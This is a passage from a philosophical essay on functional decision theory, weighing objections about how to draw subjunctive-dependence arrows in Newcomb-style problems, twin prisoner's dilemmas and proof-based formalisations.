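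Under this theorem, an arrow in an agent's graph shows up as indifference in her preferences. If she thinks that setting Y already makes Z equal to z, she won't care whether someone sets Z to z as well. With a perfect predictor, Fiona would pay nothing to have the prediction set to "one-box" once her output is "one-box", whereas an agent whose graph has no arrow to the prediction would pay a great deal. The theorem could recover either agent's graph from her preferences, and it would represent both as maximising expected utility.

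## The view that the theory is silent unless the predictor is an exact copy

Halpern and Piermont's axioms allow an arrow from the output to the prediction and also allow its absence, so an agent can't choose her graph by checking that her preferences are consistent. MacAskill and Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argue that nobody else can tell her which graph to use either. They make two complaints that need different answers. One is that Yudkowsky and Soares have left arrows unspecified, which further work could put right. The other is that no fact makes one set of arrows correct, and then further work would not help. (MacAskill's best-known counterexample, in which a follower of FDT takes a box with a bomb in it, turns on ignoring observations and not on missing arrows.)

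### A predictor who goes by nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that a predictor knows only which of the two an agent is. He also mentions a predictor who goes by the agent's past choices, and one who has painted the transparent box green because green is the agent's favourite colour and the agent will struggle not to pick it up. None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or anything like it. As with the imperfect twin, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough to create a Newcomb problem.

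MacAskill draws a dilemma from this. If FDT treats these correlations as it treats a lesion, its followers will two-box against most of the predictors anyone could describe, although the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. If the prediction does subjunctively depend on the agent's output, that dependence needs explaining, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no account of subjunctive dependence that could explain it. Here he calls FDT a "promissory note". He thinks "open problem" is too mild a description, because without such an account the verdict is undetermined even in the theory's central examples.

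MacAskill credits Demski with suggesting that a follower of FDT could two-box in these cases. Demski separates evidential Newcomb problems from functional ones. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which followers of EDT two-box, is only functional. He expects that some problems are only evidential, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would be content to two-box in those. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method.

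Several of MacAskill's readers thought two-boxing was obviously right against the nationality predictor, and one of them gave a good reason. If the predictor never fills the box for the English, an English agent has no chance of the million whatever she does, so EDT also recommends two-boxing. The 50.05% figure matters only to an agent who doesn't know the fact the predictor relies on. For an agent who knows her nationality, all three theories recommend two-boxing, so the example is only a weak objection to FDT.

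The predictor who goes by past choices is a harder case. An agent who remembers those choices learns nothing about box B by making another, so a follower of EDT two-boxes again. But a follower of FDT does not condition on what she remembers. If her graph links her present output to her earlier ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about going to the gym requires, then imagining a different output means imagining a different record and a different prediction, so she one-boxes. Without that link, she two-boxes. MacAskill describes this predictor's method completely, but his description does not determine whether the graph contains the link.

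Even a prediction based only on nationality may depend on the agent's output. Demski supposes that 10% of Scots, the agent among them, grew up reading a certain fairy tale, and that the tale has something to do with why she two-boxes. If she one-boxed, those other readers might well one-box too. Let d be the amount by which the chance of a full box rises when the agent sets her output to "one-box" instead of "two-box". One-boxing gains her d × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she should one-box if d is above 0.001. If the predictor fills the box for all Scots whenever most Scots one-box, a rise from 60% to 70% in the share who one-box doesn't affect whether the box is filled, so d is 0. If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to that share, d is 0.1, and the agent should one-box.

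A survey could show how many Scots read the tale and how they choose, but not whether they would have chosen differently if this agent's algorithm had returned a different output.

### The closest world in which a sum comes out differently

One could try to find the arrows by imagining the closest world in which the output is different and seeing what else has changed there. MacAskill tries this with 6288 + 1048. In the closest world he can imagine where the answer isn't 7336, the laws of nature are radically unlike ours, because the laws of nature rest on mathematics. Either mathematics as a whole is different there, or every mathematical claim is true because a contradiction implies everything. He concludes that this world would have no atoms, electrons or value.

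An agent who reasoned like this would have too many arrows in her graph. Every output except the one her algorithm really returns would lead to a worthless world. So as long as her real prospects were better than nothing, whatever she was going to do would come out best, whether that was one-boxing or two-boxing.

Equation (4) doesn't have this result, because nobody draws an arrow from the output node to the existence of electrons. But theorists leave that arrow out because including it would be absurd, not because they have inspected the closest world and found electrons there. MacAskill's argument therefore shows that closeness, at least as he understands it, is no guide to drawing the graph, but it doesn't rule out other guides.

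### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. He describes a series of cases that starts with a physical process, S, which resembles the lesion. S tends to make people one-box and to put money in their boxes, so a follower of FDT two-boxes. In the last case, another agent examines S and fills the box if S indicates that the person will one-box. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT now one-boxes. The cases in between have agents who examine S with little or no understanding of what they are doing. In a second series, S itself becomes more complex and agent-like in small steps until it makes predictions. FDT's verdict has to switch somewhere in each series, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny change in the physical make-up of S could cause the switch.

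Supporters of FDT reply that every theory of choice has points where its verdict switches suddenly. Demski points out that an agent who prefers an act worth 1 to an act worth 0.999 will change her mind after a very small change in the values. He adds that CDT's verdict can switch after a slight change in the bias of a coin that determines which of two causal structures is in place. Vaniver gives the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels, who will abruptly switch to the other hotel at some point if the price of the cheaper one gradually rises.

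These replies are correct about switches in general, but a traveller who chooses wrongly near her switching point loses almost nothing, because the two prices are nearly equal there. MacAskill's series would be just as harmless if d rose smoothly from 0 for the lesion to 0.98 for Newcomb's predictor, because the agent would switch at d = 0.001, where the two acts are worth the same. If an arrow is either present or absent, however, d can jump from 0 to 0.98 between one case and the next, and one-boxing then goes from costing the agent $1,000 to gaining her $979,000. Causal structure can change just as suddenly, for instance when someone cuts a wire, but then an observer can find the cut.

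Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want the dependence between prediction and action to weaken gradually as the predictor's model becomes less accurate. They write that if the model is imperfect, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated", and give the example of a calculator struck by a cosmic ray. But that calculator is built to compute the right function and occasionally fails. A crude predictor may compute a cruder function without ever malfunctioning, so her malfunction rate would not measure how closely her prediction would follow the agent's output.

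*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replaces the missing arrows with isomorphisms that an agent can test for, and accepts that the verdict will change abruptly, possibly more than once. The agent two-boxes against a predictor who uses nationality. She usually also two-boxes against a perceptive person with a good gut feeling for who will one-box, and that person predicts this correctly. She one-boxes against a full simulator. If she can detect whether she is inside the simulation, she one-boxes when simulated and two-boxes in reality, and so gets the most money.

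This rule is definite, but its verdict about the perceptive person looks wrong by the essay's own arithmetic, which weights each isomorphism by the probability that it holds. Someone who can tell that the agent will two-box would presumably have had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing if the agent had been going to one-box, and that chance is enough to make one-boxing worth more.

An agent who is unsure where a case falls in the series can average over the possibilities, which also smooths out the jump. But she can be unsure whether an arrow exists only if there is a fact about whether it does. MacAskill's series is therefore a problem for the theory if and only if there are no facts about how strongly a prediction depends on an output.

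### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill's argument about calculators would, if it worked, apply even to a perfect simulation. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. For 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, this calculator negates the sum, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that land write positive numbers with a minus sign, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that no deeper fact makes one interpretation correct. He says the same about a predictor who simulates the agent: she should one-box if the simulation's symbols are interpreted so that it ran her algorithm, and two-box if they are interpreted so that it did not.

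One of his readers replied with a simulation that answers in French, returning "deux boîtes" whenever the agent returns "two-box". The agent only has to compare the pair "one-box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two-box" and "deux boîtes", and the first pair pays more. She can do this without deciding whether the two algorithms are really the same. *Pragmatic FDT* treats the calculators similarly. They are isomorphic because adding or removing a minus sign turns either display into the other, whatever the foreign manufacturer intended.

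In the discussion of Adelstein's essay, another commenter proposed that two calculators are doing the same calculation if knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other will display, whatever notation they use. The commenter admits that this help is noticeable only when the calculation is hard enough for a shortcut to be useful. But an agent who is still deliberating does not yet know her own output, so the test works in the one case where she needs it, finding other instances of herself.

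These replies deal with the problem of notation. A follower of FDT needs a reliable way to get from her output to the predictor's, and a change of symbols doesn't prevent that.

However, any event with two possible outcomes matches a single choice between two acts if one can pick the labels afterwards. If heads means one-box, a coin that lands heads has "returned one-box". To exclude such matches, one has to fix the labels in advance and require them to work for other inputs too. MacAskill makes a related point about theories of computation, most of which count a physical process as running an algorithm if some mapping takes its physical states to the algorithm's states. There can be many such mappings, and under one of them some part of the US economy might happen to match the FDT algorithm. An agent who imagined the algorithm giving a different output would then have to imagine a different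 economy, even though the economy is irrelevant to her choice.

*Pragmatic FDT* excludes the economy by counting only isomorphisms that an agent can understand and profit from, and notes that nobody has proposed one between a brain and the US economy. That is sensible advice for an agent, but it doesn't settle whether her output really makes a difference to the economy. A reader of Adelstein's essay recommended the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation instead. It requires the parts of a physical system to correspond to the parts of the algorithm's state and to follow the same rules, even in states the system never enters. The reader thought that some part of the economy would have to contain something like a full simulation of a human brain to qualify, and accepted that an agent would then slightly influence the economy. Adelstein replied that even then he couldn't see how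 his defecting would make any difference to it.

Demski agrees with MacAskill that a good account must not connect the agent's output to the economy, and calls this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He believes there must be facts about which computation a system is running, partly because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on them. Readers who share that view of the mind have a reason to expect such facts. These facts would settle whether two systems run the same algorithm, but not how much a change in one algorithm would affect a different one.

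### Brothers, near-copies and successive versions

Adelstein presses that last question. Unlike MacAskill, he makes an exception, in a footnote, for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated. His concern is with agents that are similar but not identical. He asks whether changing his own algorithm would change his brother's, or that of an almost exact copy of himself, and whether changing the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 would change its successor, Claude Opus 4.7. He can't see what could determine how one agent in such a pair would differ in an impossible world where the other did.

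Adelstein applies this to Newcomb's problem. The predictor's simulation may reliably match what he does, but it presumably isn't exactly his own algorithm. Suppose he is going to one-box. He thinks there is clearly no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's algorithm would have returned "two-box" if his had, so unless the simulation is exact, "FDT falls silent". The objection applies to the standard example, since Yudkowsky and Soares write that the predictor is "not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent".

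According to Adelstein, FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are. The measure shouldn't depend on irrelevant features, such as whether two people make similar jokes. It also can't just be the correlation between their choices, which he argues would turn FDT into a form of EDT. He doubts that any suitable measure remains.

Adelstein adds a puzzle about someone who was psychologically identical to him at every moment before they met in a prisoner's dilemma. The other person defects, but Adelstein doesn't know this. If Adelstein is running a different algorithm, he should defect too. But if he defects, they have matched in everything, so they are running the same algorithm and he should cooperate. If he cooperates, they differ, so he should defect. He asks which act he has most reason to perform.

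The loop arises because the test for sameness includes the outputs in this dilemma, so an agent would have to know what she was going to choose before she could know whether the arrow exists. If she could establish sameness another way, such as by comparing two programs' source code before either runs, the arrow would exist whatever she chose, and there would be no loop. The puzzle therefore rules out only one way of drawing arrows.

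Adelstein's readers argued about whether such comparisons can go far enough. One gave the example of quicksort and bubble sort, two different ways to sort a list. A programmer can prove, without looking at any output, that they always give the same result. This reader added that a quicksort with a one-in-a-hundred chance of swapping two numbers at the end would still be very similar to bubble sort. Another reader answered that no general method can determine whether two programs compute the same function. More importantly, FDT must sometimes make one program's output depend on another's when the two don't always agree and neither runs the other as one of its steps. The first reader accepted that this is a real problem but saw no reason to think it can't be solved.

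Another commenter asked whether anyone had found a decision problem in which a supporter of FDT could not give the theory's answer. For voting, the commenter suggested this rule: if my influence on whether similar voters turn out is at least 0.02, I should vote. On this view, all that remains is to estimate the influence, and any difficulty in doing so comes from the world, not the theory. The rule does show, as the threshold for d does, that FDT gives conditional advice. But there must be a definite quantity to estimate. Polling could measure how strongly the voters' choices correlate, but this correlation would include the effects of shared upbringing and shared news, which an agent following FDT is supposed to ignore. Adelstein objects that nothing is left to measure once those effects are removed.

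### A twin in a translated language

One commenter gave an argument that doesn't rely on correlation at all. The agent is a program in a red room, playing the prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room. The agent is written in the programming language C. The twin is the same program written in "c", an invented language that differs from C only in that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The agent reasons as follows:

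1. Suppose that my program returns "cooperate" in my situation. Then there is a trace, a complete record of the steps by which it does so. I can't write the trace out, because my present reasoning is part of it, but I can reason about it.
2. If I replace "red" with "blue" and "blue" with "red" throughout, every step still follows the rules of the language. So my program would also return "cooperate" if it were in the blue room and its twin were in the red one.
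3. Translating a program between C and c never changes its behaviour. So my twin, who is in the blue room and runs the translation, returns "cooperate" too.
4. By the same steps, if my program returns "defect", so does my twin's. Mutual cooperation is better for me than mutual defection, so I cooperate.

The agent proves that her twin's output equals hers, whichever output that is, so she draws the arrow. She doesn't have to ask which impossible world is nearest. In this example, then, whether the arrow belongs in the graph depends on a fact that both sides can check. The argument also applies to MacAskill's calculators and the French simulation, since in each case a fixed rule translates every output of one system into an output of the other.

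Step 2 works only if the program treats the two colours alike. If it breaks ties alphabetically, putting "blue" before "red", the altered trace may include a step that the language doesn't allow. The agent must also avoid relying on a proof of what she will return. If she had already proved that she cooperates, supposing that she defects would give her a contradiction, from which she could derive anything about her twin.

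Within those limits, the argument covers somewhat more than exact translations. It works for programs as different as quicksort and bubble sort, provided that someone can prove they compute the same function. It also allows for noise. If a predictor runs a translated copy of the agent and then misreads the result 1% of the time, the agent can prove that the prediction will match her output 99% of the time, so she one-boxes, just as Fiona does. Adelstein is therefore wrong if he means that the whole predictor must be exact, because an exact copy somewhere in the predictor's method is enough.

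But the argument doesn't cover his brother or a predictor who works from a rough mental model. It doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 either, because nobody has a rule that converts each step of the first into a step of the second. An agent might prove that her brother's algorithm returns "cooperate", but if the proof never mentions her own output, she has no reason to draw an arrow. Adelstein's objection stands in these cases, because the arrow is missing and no one has said what kind of fact would justify one.

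How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent gives probability c to the predictor's having an exact copy of her. Let e be the unknown effect of her output on the chance of a full box if the predictor has no such copy. Overall,

d = c + (1 − c) × e

If e isn't negative, meaning that inexact predictors don't respond perversely, d is at least c. With the usual payoffs, even a very small c is then enough to make one-boxing better, so the agent doesn't need to know e. In Adelstein's version of the problem, the predictor puts only $2,000 in the opaque box and the other box holds $1,000, so one-boxing is better only if d is above 0.5. An agent who is 1% confident that the predictor has an exact copy of her would need e to be above about 0.49, and she has no way to find out whether it is.

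## The view that the supposition should be about a possible agent

When no part of the predictor is an exact copy of the agent, she has to ask how a merely similar process would behave if her own algorithm returned something it can't return. Schwarz doubts that she needs to suppose anything impossible. She could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Some possible agents choose A, so this supposition, unlike a false sum, could have been true. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an agent who follows FDT is certain that she does, and stays certain whatever she supposes. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason for this but finds none in their paper.

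The choice of supposition can change what an agent should do. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, an agent knows that having children would make her life miserable, and has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 40 and non-existence 0, and that her father's choice would change with hers with probability m. Staying childless is then worth (1 − m) × 100, so under FDT she should have children if m is above 0.6. If she supposes only that she herself is the kind of agent who stays childless, her father's choice does not change, and she stays childless.

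### The algorithm she has and the algorithm she might have had

Kocurek turns Schwarz's suggestion into a precise alternative to the original theory. The alternative relies on an ambiguity in phrases such as "the function this calculator computes". On the rigid (*de re*) reading, the phrase refers to addition, the function the calculator really computes, even when one is describing an imaginary situation. To suppose that this function returns 3159 for 6288 + 1048 is to suppose something impossible about addition. On the non-rigid (*de dicto*) reading, the phrase refers in each possible world to whatever function the calculator computes there. The factory could have wired the calculator differently, so the function it computes could have returned 3159.

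Kocurek writes the expected utility of an option a as

FDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) × V(a, s)

Δ is the decision situation, made up of the agent's probabilities, options and utilities. δ is her algorithm, which scores each option, and "argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a" means that a gets the highest score. The double bar means "if it were the case that", so the formula uses the probability that state s would hold if her algorithm gave a the highest score. V(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. Yudkowsky and Soares read δ rigidly. Kocurek's alternative replaces it with δ̂, which stands in each possible world for the algorithm the agent has there.

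He argues that this version is enough to give the verdicts FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. That seems right if the agent holds fixed everything that came before her algorithm. Newcomb's predictor studied the agent, so if her algorithm had been different, the predictor would have studied that one. The lesion was there from birth, so it stays fixed. The arrow to the prediction is now an ordinary causal arrow, so we can test it directly by showing the predictor different programs.

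The non-rigid reading also undercuts Soares and Levinstein's reason for ruling out an arrow from the lesion to the output node in Murder Lesion. They argued that no lesion can alter what a fixed function returns, but a lesion can alter which function someone has. They say that with that arrow, FDT would give the same answer as CDT, and CDT's answer is unstable here. The more confident the agent becomes that she will shoot, the likelier she thinks it is that she has the lesion and will miss. She settles at a 25% chance of having it, where shooting is worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as not shooting.

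### When the two readings coincide

The two readings give the same results for an agent who satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1

The agent can suppose that her algorithm, whatever it is, favours a, or that the particular algorithm she actually has favours a. Under either supposition, she remains certain that she would have the algorithm she actually has.

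Given Robustness and a modest assumption that Kocurek adds, each option has the same expected utility on both readings. Suppose that whatever algorithm she has favours a. By Robustness, it is her real algorithm, so her real algorithm favours a. Now suppose that her real algorithm favours a. By Robustness, she would still have it, so whatever algorithm she has favours a. Each supposition therefore makes the other certain, and Kocurek assumes that two such suppositions give every other claim the same probability.

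Robustness is a strong condition. Kocurek notes that it violates a principle proposed by the philosopher Daniel Nolan, that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one. An agent who supposes that her algorithm favours a could consider a possible world where she has a different algorithm. Robustness requires her to skip all such worlds and consider an impossible one, where her actual algorithm returns something it doesn't return.

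Kocurek thinks that people seldom satisfy the condition, because they don't know which function represents their decision-making and are unsure which one they would have had. He allows exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code. FDT's developers had such agents in mind from the start. Kocurek says that supporters of FDT must deal with counterpossibles directly for these agents, and he defends counterpossibles for that purpose.

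But knowing one's own code isn't enough for Robustness, which is about what an agent holds fixed when she supposes something. A farmer who knows that his sprinkler is off can still suppose that it is on. Jessica Taylor applies the same idea to source code in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. A robot learns that its source code is A and then does X. Later it runs A and confirms that A returns X in that situation. If it then supposes that it had done Y, it seems to need an impossible world in which A returns Y. Taylor answers with what she calls "policy-dependent source code": if the robot had done Y, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have seen B when it looked. The robot knows its code perfectly but doesn't satisfy Robustness, because it doesn't hold that code fixed when it supposes that it had done Y.

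### Predictors of the real function

Kocurek's reading resembles FDT′, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, in which the agent imitates the best function on a list that leaves out her real one, d. Suppose that f₁ on the list one-boxes and f₂ two-boxes. If the agent holds the prediction of d fixed when she imagines using either, f₂ does better by $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore object that, to favor f₁, she must imagine the predictor treating d as though it behaved like f₁, which is again an impossible supposition.

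Whether this objection also defeats Kocurek's reading depends on when we suppose the agent acquired the other function. If she acquired it after the prediction, the objection is correct. But she can suppose that she had f₁ all along. The predictor would then have studied an agent with f₁ and predicted one-boxing with the usual 99% accuracy. The predictor doesn't have to misjudge d, because the agent being studied doesn't have it. Having f₁ is therefore worth far more than having f₂, so the agent copies f₁ and one-boxes. Her real function, d, leads her to do this, so a predictor who studied d will probably have foreseen it and filled the box.

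The objection does succeed when the match doesn't come from studying the agent. Suppose a stranger on another planet independently wrote a program that computes d, and the agent now plays the prisoner's dilemma against it. If the agent's function had been different, the stranger's program would still compute d. So on Kocurek's reading she should defect, unless she also supposes that the stranger wrote a different program, which her supposition about herself doesn't imply. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to cooperate, since they introduced subjunctive dependence partly to cover agreement between calculators that share no history.

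Ordinary twins fall between these cases. If the agent supposes that only her own algorithm had been different, her twin's algorithm stays the same and she defects. If she supposes that the genes or source code that produced both algorithms had been different, her twin's algorithm changes too and she cooperates. "I am the kind of agent who cooperates" is true in both scenarios, so someone still has to decide how far back the difference goes.

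### Which other agent she would be

"I am the kind of agent who two-boxes" is true of a causal decision theorist, of someone who tossed a coin and of someone who dislikes money. Taylor concedes that her view doesn't determine which code the robot would have had. She thinks this makes no difference in most decision problems but is still a theoretical difficulty.

In the discussion of *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Demski argued that the choice of supposition could make a large difference. In the example, an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which always gives 10, and going right, which gives 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it looks for the most probable world in which its programming would make it go right despite everything it has observed. That world may be very different from the real one, and going right might give 100 there. The agent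 would then go right in the real world and get 5 instead of 10.

Demski also imagines a series of alternative selves. The Nth self goes right if there have been at least N turns and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of these selves live in worlds much better than the real one, then by about N = 10 the agent will have found a self worth imitating. The agent will then go right whenever its share of right turns falls to a tenth, and will average 9.5 a turn instead of 10. Demski admits he is guessing at how such an agent would reason.

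Taylor replied that it is stranger still to suppose that a perfect maximiser's computation favours the worse option, and that an agent that went right should conclude that it isn't a perfect maximiser. That is a fair point about which scenario is more believable, but Demski objects that a believable scenario can be a poor guide to action. An agent using a logical graph avoids his problem because the graph has no arrow from the agent's output to the payoff for going right. Taylor also expects her view to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat what sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy.

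Another commenter proposed supposing the smallest possible change, which is that the robot's code had been A′, an algorithm exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way of developing her view. It makes the supposition much more definite, and it answers Schwarz's question about what an algorithm would return in other problems, since it would return whatever it returns now. But on this proposal the woman who hates exercise will skip the gym, because going today would not change any of her later decisions, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of FDT would go.

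### Learning what one's algorithm returns

Adelstein considers a simpler repair that needs only ordinary probabilities. The agent asks how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes, and how much if she learned that it two-boxes. She then chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. This is close to the evidential version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote.

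Adelstein says the repair turns FDT into "updateless EDT", which recommends the act that one would have expected, at the start of time, to yield the most utility. Like FDT, updateless EDT recommends one-boxing when the boxes are transparent, because it evaluates the act by what the agent would have expected before seeing the million. It also recommends refusing to pay in XOR blackmail, because before any letter arrives, learning that one's algorithm would pay is no evidence about termites.

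His first counterexample is a predictor who checks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing, and fills the box for people without it. An agent's choice has no effect on whether she has the gene. Suppose that the payoffs are Adelstein's smaller ones, $2,000 and $1,000, that half the population has the gene, and that 90% of people with it two-box, as do 10% of people without it. An agent who learned that her algorithm one-boxes would be 90% confident that she lacks the gene, and would expect $1,800. If she learned that it two-boxes, she would expect 0.1 × $2,000 + $1,000 = $1,200. Under the repair, she should therefore one-box. With a logical graph that has no arrow from her output to the gene, the box has a 50% chance of being full either way, so she expects $1,000 from one-boxing and $2,000 from two-boxing.

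The smoking lesion problem has the same result. Learning that one's algorithm returns "smoke" is evidence of the lesion, so the agent refrains, as a follower of EDT does. One could try to block this by letting the agent revise her expectations only about other algorithms, since cancer isn't an algorithm. Adelstein answers with a case in which the lesion is harmless, but an algorithm checks whether a person has it. If she does, the algorithm damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Learning that her own algorithm returns "don't smoke" would lead her to expect that the checking algorithm had not harmed her, so she refrains again, although her choice has no effect on what that algorithm found.

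These examples work if the agent learns only that her algorithm, whatever it is, returns a certain act, but not if she already knows that she follows FDT and knows all its inputs. Everyone who runs FDT on those inputs makes the same choice, with or without the gene, so learning what FDT returns tells her nothing about her genes, and she two-boxes. But this is the rigid reading again. Once she has worked out that FDT returns "two-box", she can no longer condition on its returning "one-box", because that has probability zero. Under the statistical repair, she therefore either conditions on something that may be impossible or relies on a correlation that FDT is supposed to ignore. Kocurek's reading avoids both problems in the gene case, provided that she holds fixed whatever came before her algorithm.

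Adelstein also compares the gene-reading predictor with one who simulates the agent and is wrong in exactly the same cases. He thinks FDT recommends two-boxing against the gene-reader and one-boxing against the simulator, even though the two always make the same prediction. One of his readers replied that FDT recommends two-boxing against both. If the simulation goes wrong exactly when the agent's choice doesn't match her gene, then the simulated choice always follows the gene, and FDT's recommendation doesn't affect it. The reply is convincing, because a process that tracks only the gene isn't simulating the agent's reasoning.

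### Forgetting one's own choice

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong 2019) proposes that the agent forget her choice rather than imagine learning it. An agent who knows everything about herself and her surroundings can consistently imagine only one act, the one she will perform. So she erases her knowledge of that act, and of anything that implies it, until more than one act is consistent with what she still knows. She then compares the consistent scenarios and picks the best. Leong calls these scenarios "raw counterfactuals" and contrasts them with those of CDT, in which someone remains the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, then "magically" cooperates.

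Suppose that the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem is perfect. An agent who sees a full box is certain to one-box, since the box would otherwise be empty. To have a real choice, she erases both what she will do and the fact that the box is full. Two kinds of agent are then possible. One-boxers see the million and get it, while two-boxers see an empty box and get $1,000. She therefore one-boxes. Leong notes that the predictor has to work out what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, even though no two-boxer can see one. The predictor can do this by simulating the agent's response to an input that represents a full box.

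The method also deals with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows that it maximises utility. Taking the $5 would contradict that knowledge, so the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is $10 − $5p, so p should be 0.

Forgetting too much causes trouble when one decision leads to another. Suppose that one-boxers will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that she maximises utility, she can't tell how much one-boxers or two-boxers will end up with. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three decisions. The best one-boxing policy pays $1,002,000 and the best two-boxing policy pays $10,001,000, so here she should two-box.

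To connect this to FDT, Leong replaces the agent's function f with another function, f′, that actually returns the act the agent is considering, and substitutes f′ into every process subjunctively linked to the agent. This gives the right answer even for the stranger's program on another planet, but only if one already knows that the program is linked to the agent. Leong also requires f′ to resemble f in ways that the post doesn't state. The logical graph was supposed to settle both which processes are linked to the agent and how f′ must resemble f.

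The verdict about transparent boxes depends on the predictor being perfect. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, an agent who sees a full box might be a one-boxer or a two-boxer whom the predictor misjudged. Both acts are consistent with what the agent knows, and Leong says such cases need no erasure. The agent should then two-box, which yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. A follower of FDT one-boxes whether the predictor is perfect or 99% accurate.

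Leong later became dissatisfied with dropping the observation of the million. In *Open Box Newcomb's Problem*, the agent instead weakens "I see a full box" to "I see a full box, or the predictor is simulating me seeing one". This makes two-boxers possible again, since the predictor can simulate a two-boxer looking at a full box and then leave the real box empty. Leong says that relaxing this assumption rather than another is natural only as "a matter of social convention and not mathematics". An agent who keeps the observation of the million and drops the assumption that the predictor is perfect takes both boxes.

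## The view that the graph can be constructed

If social convention decides which assumption an agent relaxes, two agents with different conventions can face the same problem and reach different verdicts. A procedure for constructing the graph would prevent this. It would take a description of the problem and the agent's algorithm, and return the arrows that equation (4) needs. Researchers have proposed several partial procedures since 2015, but in each a person still specifies some of the dependencies by hand.

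### A node for every algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried to give UDT a precise definition in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, two years before FDT was named. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

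Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt uses a graph in which every algorithm has its own node. The agent evaluates each act by setting her own node, essentially as in equation (4). This requires the graph itself and a method for carrying changes through it, but they could supply neither.

Building the graph requires picking out algorithms from the physical processes that run them. A description of the world as transistors or molecules has no item labelled "the agent's algorithm", and a copy of the agent might be written in another programming language or deliberately obscure code. Finding every perfect copy would still not be enough. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The natural graph has two arrows into the opponent's act, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of randomness. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and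 defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. A program that searched for copies might find the agent's algorithm inside the opponent, but not the random switch or how the two combine.

Changes are easy to carry through the graph when one algorithm refers directly to another's output, as this opponent's algorithm does. Soares and Fallenstein did not know what should happen to an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or to one that works from an imperfect model of the agent. Adelstein's objection about brothers and near-copies concerns the same cases.

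### Searching for proofs

Their second attempt needs no graph. The environment is itself a program, E(), which contains the agent's program, A(), somewhere inside it. If one can prove what E() returns when A() returns a certain act, one knows what the act is worth without drawing any arrows. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to express facts about programs. The procedure has four steps:

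1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, o, take each act a in turn and look for a proof of "if A() returns a, then E() returns o".
3. Return the first act that has such a proof. If no act has one, move on to the next outcome.
4. If the list runs out, return whichever act comes first in alphabetical order.

In the prisoner's dilemma the list is 3, 2, 1, 0. There is no proof that cooperating leads to 3, and none that defecting does, because the twin would defect too. When the search reaches 2, it finds a proof for cooperating and returns cooperation. The procedure doesn't need to be told that the opponent is a copy. If the opponent is the same program in a different language, the proof can establish that as one of its steps, as the agent in the red room did for her twin in the blue one.

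The search may never end if no proof exists, so the procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a computation will finish. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice and do not intend anyone to run the definition. More seriously, the procedure works only if there is a proof of what an act leads to. When the outcome depends on chance, there may be no such proof. Other agents can also make the answer unprovable in Peano arithmetic, for example by searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

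The procedure can also go wrong in very simple cases, because some of the proofs it finds are misleading. Consider a program called const Low, which always returns "Low". Its options are High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Suppose someone uses the procedure to find the best option for const Low, and it tries Med before High:

1. Peano arithmetic proves that const Low does not return Med, since one can simply follow the program's only step.
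2. Since anything follows from a falsehood, Peano arithmetic also proves "if A() returns Med, then E() returns 3".
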